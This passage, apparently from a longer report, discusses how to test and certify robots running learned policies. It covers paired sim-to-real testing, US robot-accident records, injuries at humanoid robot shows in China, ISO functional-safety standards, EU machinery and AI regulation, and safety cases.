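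A second policy, a version of $\pi_0$, had an average real score of 0.983 in one set of conditions. The real scores had a variance of only 0.014, while the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029. The correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05, and adding simulated runs did not narrow the interval.

The same thing can easily happen in safety tests. In *MANIGUARD*'s changed Clutter scenes, the simulator recorded no violations in 90 runs, while the real arm had 53 in 90. Because every $f$ is zero, the formula returns the hardware result, 59%, with the same precision as the hardware runs alone.

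Even a simulator that looks perfect can't support a claim about very rare violations. If simulation and reality agree in all 60 pairs, with no violations in either, the real robot could still violate a limit without the simulator predicting it in up to 4.9% of scenarios ($1 - 0.05^{1/60}$, at 95% confidence). Reducing that figure to below 1% takes 299 pairs, as many real runs as a test without a simulator would need. Paired runs are therefore most useful for fairly common violations, such as the shank collisions that ANYmal had in 10–29% of its step crossings.

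## Accident records, standards and the law

Thousands of robots at work might have accidents too rare to appear in a test, but the official accident records mostly cover factory robots that repeat programmed motions. The records rarely identify the type of controller and don't count the hours people spent near the robots, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate for learned policies. Safety standards avoid the need for such a rate by rating separate safety functions, such as an emergency stop, whose failure rates engineers can calculate. No such standard exists yet for robots that have to balance, and the committee writing one aims to publish it in 2028.

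### What the official counts contain

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths, found by searching the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless" and then reading each description. Stationary rather than mobile robots were involved in 34 of the deaths, and in 32 of the 41, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Most of the machines appeared to be traditional industrial robots, for which the best protection is to cut the power and lock it off before anyone enters the cell.

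The total depends on the definition of a robot. NIOSH, the US workplace-safety institute where Layne works, had earlier counted 61 deaths for 1992–2015, more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne thinks his search missed some cases because the descriptions were short and his keyword list was limited. A keyword search alone can also include unrelated deaths. The matches for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a list from the US workplace-safety regulator, include a worker who died of natural causes.

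*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examines severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA, and *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reviews insurance claims.

| Record | Period | Total | Robots involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, United States | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 stationary, 7 mobile |
| Severe injuries reported to OSHA | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 stationary, 23 mobile |
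| Compensation claims, Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 937 fixed, 64 mobile, 75 unclear |

Accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations or fractures of the head and torso, while those with mobile robots mainly caused broken legs and feet. Many of the Ohio claims were much milder, with about 85% involving only medical treatment or at most a week off work. A fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts into a machine. In 202 claims the robot was switched off.

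Suresh and colleagues classify three quarters of the claims as collaborative, but this is not evidence that robots designed to work beside people are especially dangerous. The reviewers worked from descriptions of one to three sentences, and the category covers tasks such as welding and material handling. The claims also begin in 2001, before arms with built-in force limits were common.

Ohio's yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed. This is plausible, but the study doesn't count robots or the hours people worked beside them. Fewer workers on the factory floor would also reduce claims.

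None of these studies separates robots that run learned policies from those that run conventional programs. An arm that repeats a recorded path and one that runs a vision-language-action model would both count as stationary robots. The records also cover only people at work, so they would not include a child injured at a robot show.

### Injuries at robot shows

Several recent accidents with humanoid robots happened in front of spectators. China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊, 2026), in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, describes three that caused injuries. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) identifies the robot in one of them as a Unitree G1 and reports a fourth incident, at a school.

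| Place and date | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Science museum, Xiangyang, November 2025 | A Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. | The museum blamed the operator for misjudging the safe distance and making an error at the controls. |
| Shopping centre, Chengdu, February 2026 | A humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who had soft-tissue bruising. | None given |
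| School sports day, Xinjiang, May 2026 | A robot fell over and kept throwing kicks while performers backed away. | NDTV attributes the fall to confusion caused by the crowd, without supporting evidence. |
| Botanical garden, Urumqi, June 2026 | A G1 kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show. He was not seriously hurt. | Park staff were operating the robot. |

An accident attributed to "operator error" may still involve a learned policy, because an operator may press a button that starts a kick and a policy trained by reinforcement learning may then move the joints. In Urumqi, the operator could have started the kick at the wrong moment, or the robot could have drifted towards the boy during its routine. In Chengdu, a bad position estimate, a wrong command, a policy error or a hardware fault could explain the change of path. The robots' logs could settle the matter, but nobody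 has published them.

There was no physical barrier between the robot and the spectators in Xiangyang, Chengdu or Urumqi. A fence would probably have prevented all three injuries, whatever the cause inside the robot. The Xiangyang operator was still in training, and the girl's family asked for proof of his qualifications but received none. The Urumqi park responded by taping a joke apology to the robot's chest and advertising more martial-arts shows, according to *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (Liberty Times 自由時報, 2026).

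The number of hours these robots spent near people is also unknown. Three injuries in 10,000 hours of shows would be a rate of 300 per million hours, while three in a million hours would be a rate of 3 per million. China Newsweek cites estimates that China's robot-rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026. If the market grows that fast, a rise in injuries could simply reflect more shows. Mild injuries that nobody filmed may also never reach the press.

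### Allegations about Figure's robots

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in the United States in November 2025, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to his complaint, Figure's robots were a danger to employees and powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure told CNBC that it had fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

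A complaint presents one side's account, not a court's finding. Even if the refrigerator incident happened as described, it would show that the robot could produce a dangerous force, but not how often it did. The public allegations don't establish whether a learned policy, a remote operator or a hardware fault caused the movement, or how many hours the robots had worked around employees. Test logs and impact measurements would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

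### From a hazard to a required failure rate

Machinery standards start with a risk assessment. The engineer defines where and how people will use the machine, lists its hazards, and estimates how severe and how likely each injury is. ISO 12100, the general standard for this process, sets an order for reducing the risks. The engineer first removes or reduces hazards through design, for example by using a lighter arm, then adds guards or protective controls, and finally warns users about whatever risk remains.

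A safety function is a protective control, such as stopping the arm within 0.5 seconds when someone breaks a light beam. ISO 13849-1 rates safety functions by performance level (PL). Each level sets a range for the average rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
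| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The engineer chooses a level by considering whether the injury could be permanent, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. A kick to the face can cause permanent injury, children may stand near the robot throughout a show, and a five-year-old can't be expected to dodge. These answers lead to PL e on the standard's risk graph.

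Nobody has to run a light curtain for millions of hours to justify its rating. Suppose one channel of the stop circuit fails dangerously once in 30 years on average. That is 3.8 failures per million hours, or PL b. The engineer adds a second channel and a monitor that detects 90% of faults in either. Over 20 years of use, each channel has an unnoticed fault about 3.3% of the time on average. The function fails if the other channel breaks down during that time, or if one event disables both. Assuming that 2% of faults affect both channels, the combined rate is roughly

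$$2 \times 0.033 \times 3.8 \;+\; 0.02 \times 3.8 \;\approx\; 0.33 \text{ per million hours}$$

which meets PL d. The calculation works because manufacturers have failure data for switches and relays, and because most of their faults occur independently. The rating also requires measures against design and software errors, which the formula doesn't cover.

### Distance and contact limits for robot arms

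ISO 10218 applies these principles to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including its tools, fences and workpieces. The 2011 edition set PL d as the general requirement for safety functions. The 2025 edition sets requirements for each function, adds cybersecurity, and incorporates the ISO/TS 15066 guidance on shared workspaces. It refers to collaborative applications rather than collaborative robots because an otherwise safe arm becomes dangerous when it holds a sharp tool such as a knife.

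One way to protect people in a shared workspace is to stop the robot before anyone reaches it. Leaving out margins for measurement error and reach, the required distance is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the reaction time, $t_s$ is the stopping time and $d_s$ is the robot's stopping distance. Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. The distance is 1.1 metres. A humanoid at the same speed might need 1.5 seconds and 0.75 metres to reach a stable stance, which raises the distance to 3.4 metres. If it could fall over while stopping, the engineer would also have to add its height.

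The other way is to allow contact but limit its force. ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring with stiffness $k$. If all the energy of the impact compresses the spring, the highest permitted speed is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \Big(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\Big)^{-1}$$

where $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the effective masses of the body part and the moving part of the robot. For the abdomen, the specification gives a stiffness of 10 N/mm, an effective mass of 40 kg and a limit of 110 N for sustained pressing, or 220 N for a brief impact. If a robot's leg has an effective mass of 5 kg, its foot may touch the abdomen at no more than about 1 m/s. At 4 m/s, the model predicts a force of about 840 N, almost four times the limit.

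The specification also sets a pressure limit for each body region, because a narrow edge hurts more than a padded surface at the same force. It prohibits any impact to the face. Its limits come largely from pain tests on healthy adults, so they don't establish a safe force for a child.

### Why a stop function is easier to certify than a policy

*Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (Hsu, 2026) argues that robot safety frameworks were designed for predictable systems in controlled settings. A trained policy can be predictable in the narrow sense that the same input always produces the same output, but its failures come from what it learned, and no one has a table of failure rates for such failures.

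Redundancy helps much less with learned errors than with worn relays. If a policy misjudges wet floors, a second copy will make the same mistake at the same moment. A policy with a different network design might still share the error if both were trained in the same simulator. The developer therefore could not justify the 2% figure for shared faults used in the relay example. Without a failure rate calculated from components, the developer would need the millions of failure-free hours that a direct test requires.

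The stop function also has a short specification, so an engineer can break the light beam in every relevant operating mode and time the response. The requirement to "carry boxes without hurting anyone" covers far more situations than a tester could list. Each retraining changes the policy's behaviour, but not the light curtain or its relays.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to protect people from equipment that AI controls. In the second arrangement, the policy needs no performance level of its own. For example, a robot arm can run an unreliable policy behind a fence if opening the gate reliably cuts the arm's power.

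This arrangement leaves several hazards uncovered. A light curtain can't detect that the arm is about to drop a jar or heat a sealed tin. In a shared workspace, no fence separates people from the robot, and a force limit doesn't prevent hot soup from spilling on them. On a humanoid, a PL d rating may cover only the stop signal and not the balancing policy that has to keep the robot upright.

### Rules for walking robots in late 2026

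ISO is developing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that fall when they lose power. It will cover two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled machines, because the committee could not easily agree on a definition of "humanoid". Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the trade group Association for Advancing Automation, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that ISO approved the project in May 2025, that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and that they aim to publish around May 2028.

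Another standard for walking robots, ISO 18646-5:2026, is already available. ISO (2026) published it in July to cover the locomotion performance of legged service robots. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reported in September 2026 that it includes tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles. According to ISO's summary, it is not intended for verifying or validating safety requirements. A manufacturer could use it to compare how well robots climb stairs, but a good result would not show that a robot is safe to stand next to.

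China introduced a national standards system for humanoids in 2026. According to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper that cites Chinese state media, more than 120 institutions developed it under a technical committee of the industry ministry. It has six parts:

- common foundations
- brain-like and intelligent computing
- limbs and components
- complete machines
- applications
- safety and ethics

The system organises standards for the whole industry, so its existence doesn't show that a particular robot is safe. A buyer needs to know which standard the robot met and in which test. In August 2026, an amusement-park manager told China Newsweek that there was still no uniform standard for robot shows. Operators decided for themselves whether to use a stage, a cordon or a safety attendant.

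In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks and meet the regulation's safety requirements before they sell a machine. If they follow a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially referenced, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, manufacturers have to justify their own solution.

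Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a machine-written summary of a trade guide, reports that no harmonised standard fully covers a walking humanoid. It also describes the legged-locomotion standard, ISO 18646-5, as unpublished. That was out of date by September, but ISO 18646-5 is not a safety standard, so the gap in coverage remains. The summary adds that the applicable standards depend on how the robot is used, so the same humanoid could fall under different standards in a factory and in a hotel lobby.

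The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Whether this includes a network that stops learning before it goes on sale is debatable. If it does, the rule could cover a learned balancing policy that the robot's emergency stop depends on. It probably would not cover a policy that only chooses which box to lift, on a robot with a separate conventional safety system. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space.

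The EU's AI Act overlaps with these rules. In its 2024 version, an AI system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a machine that needed an outside assessment. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

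The compromise the Council and Parliament announced in May 2026 was also meant to spare machinery makers from applying both laws directly. The European Commission would instead add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Developers should work from the consolidated legal text, because older guides describe the 2024 arrangement. The postponement does not delay the Machinery Regulation, so a humanoid sold in February 2027 has to meet it.

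### The safety case

A safety case combines separate pieces of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. It is useful when the standards are incomplete and a learned policy controls the robot, because the developer can't then rely on a single certificate. For each hazard, the developer makes a claim, gives the evidence for it and explains why that evidence is sufficient. The developer also records the assumptions that could turn out to be wrong.

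For a humanoid that carries 5 kg boxes in a fenced warehouse area, part of the case might look like this.

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hits someone who enters | It stops before the person can reach it | Rating of the gate switch, and stopping distances measured at full speed and load | A wet floor that lengthens the stop |
| The robot falls while stopping | It lands inside the fence, away from the entrance | Emergency stops in mid-stride, and the distance from the fence to the robot's route | An update that changes the gait or the route |
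| The robot drops a box on someone | Nobody is within range while it carries one | Fence inspection, gate records and measured drop distances | Workers who prop the gate open |

Writing the argument down can reveal that good evidence is still too weak. Suppose someone opens the gate once every 100 hours, stopping the robot 10,000 times per million hours. If the robot stays upright in all 299 test stops, the tests show with 95% confidence only that it falls in at most about 1% of stops, which would still allow 100 falls per million hours. The real rate may be far lower, but showing that would take a huge number of test stops. Moving the robot's route far enough from the gate would cost much less and make most of those falls harmless to people.

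Safety cases can also become paperwork that supports a decision someone has already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. An independent reviewer who tries to disprove each claim is good protection against this, especially if the reviewer can demand new tests.

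A developer has to update the safety case when the robot changes. After retraining the walking policy, for example, the developer has to test stopping distances and mid-stride stops again, but the gate switch keeps its rating.
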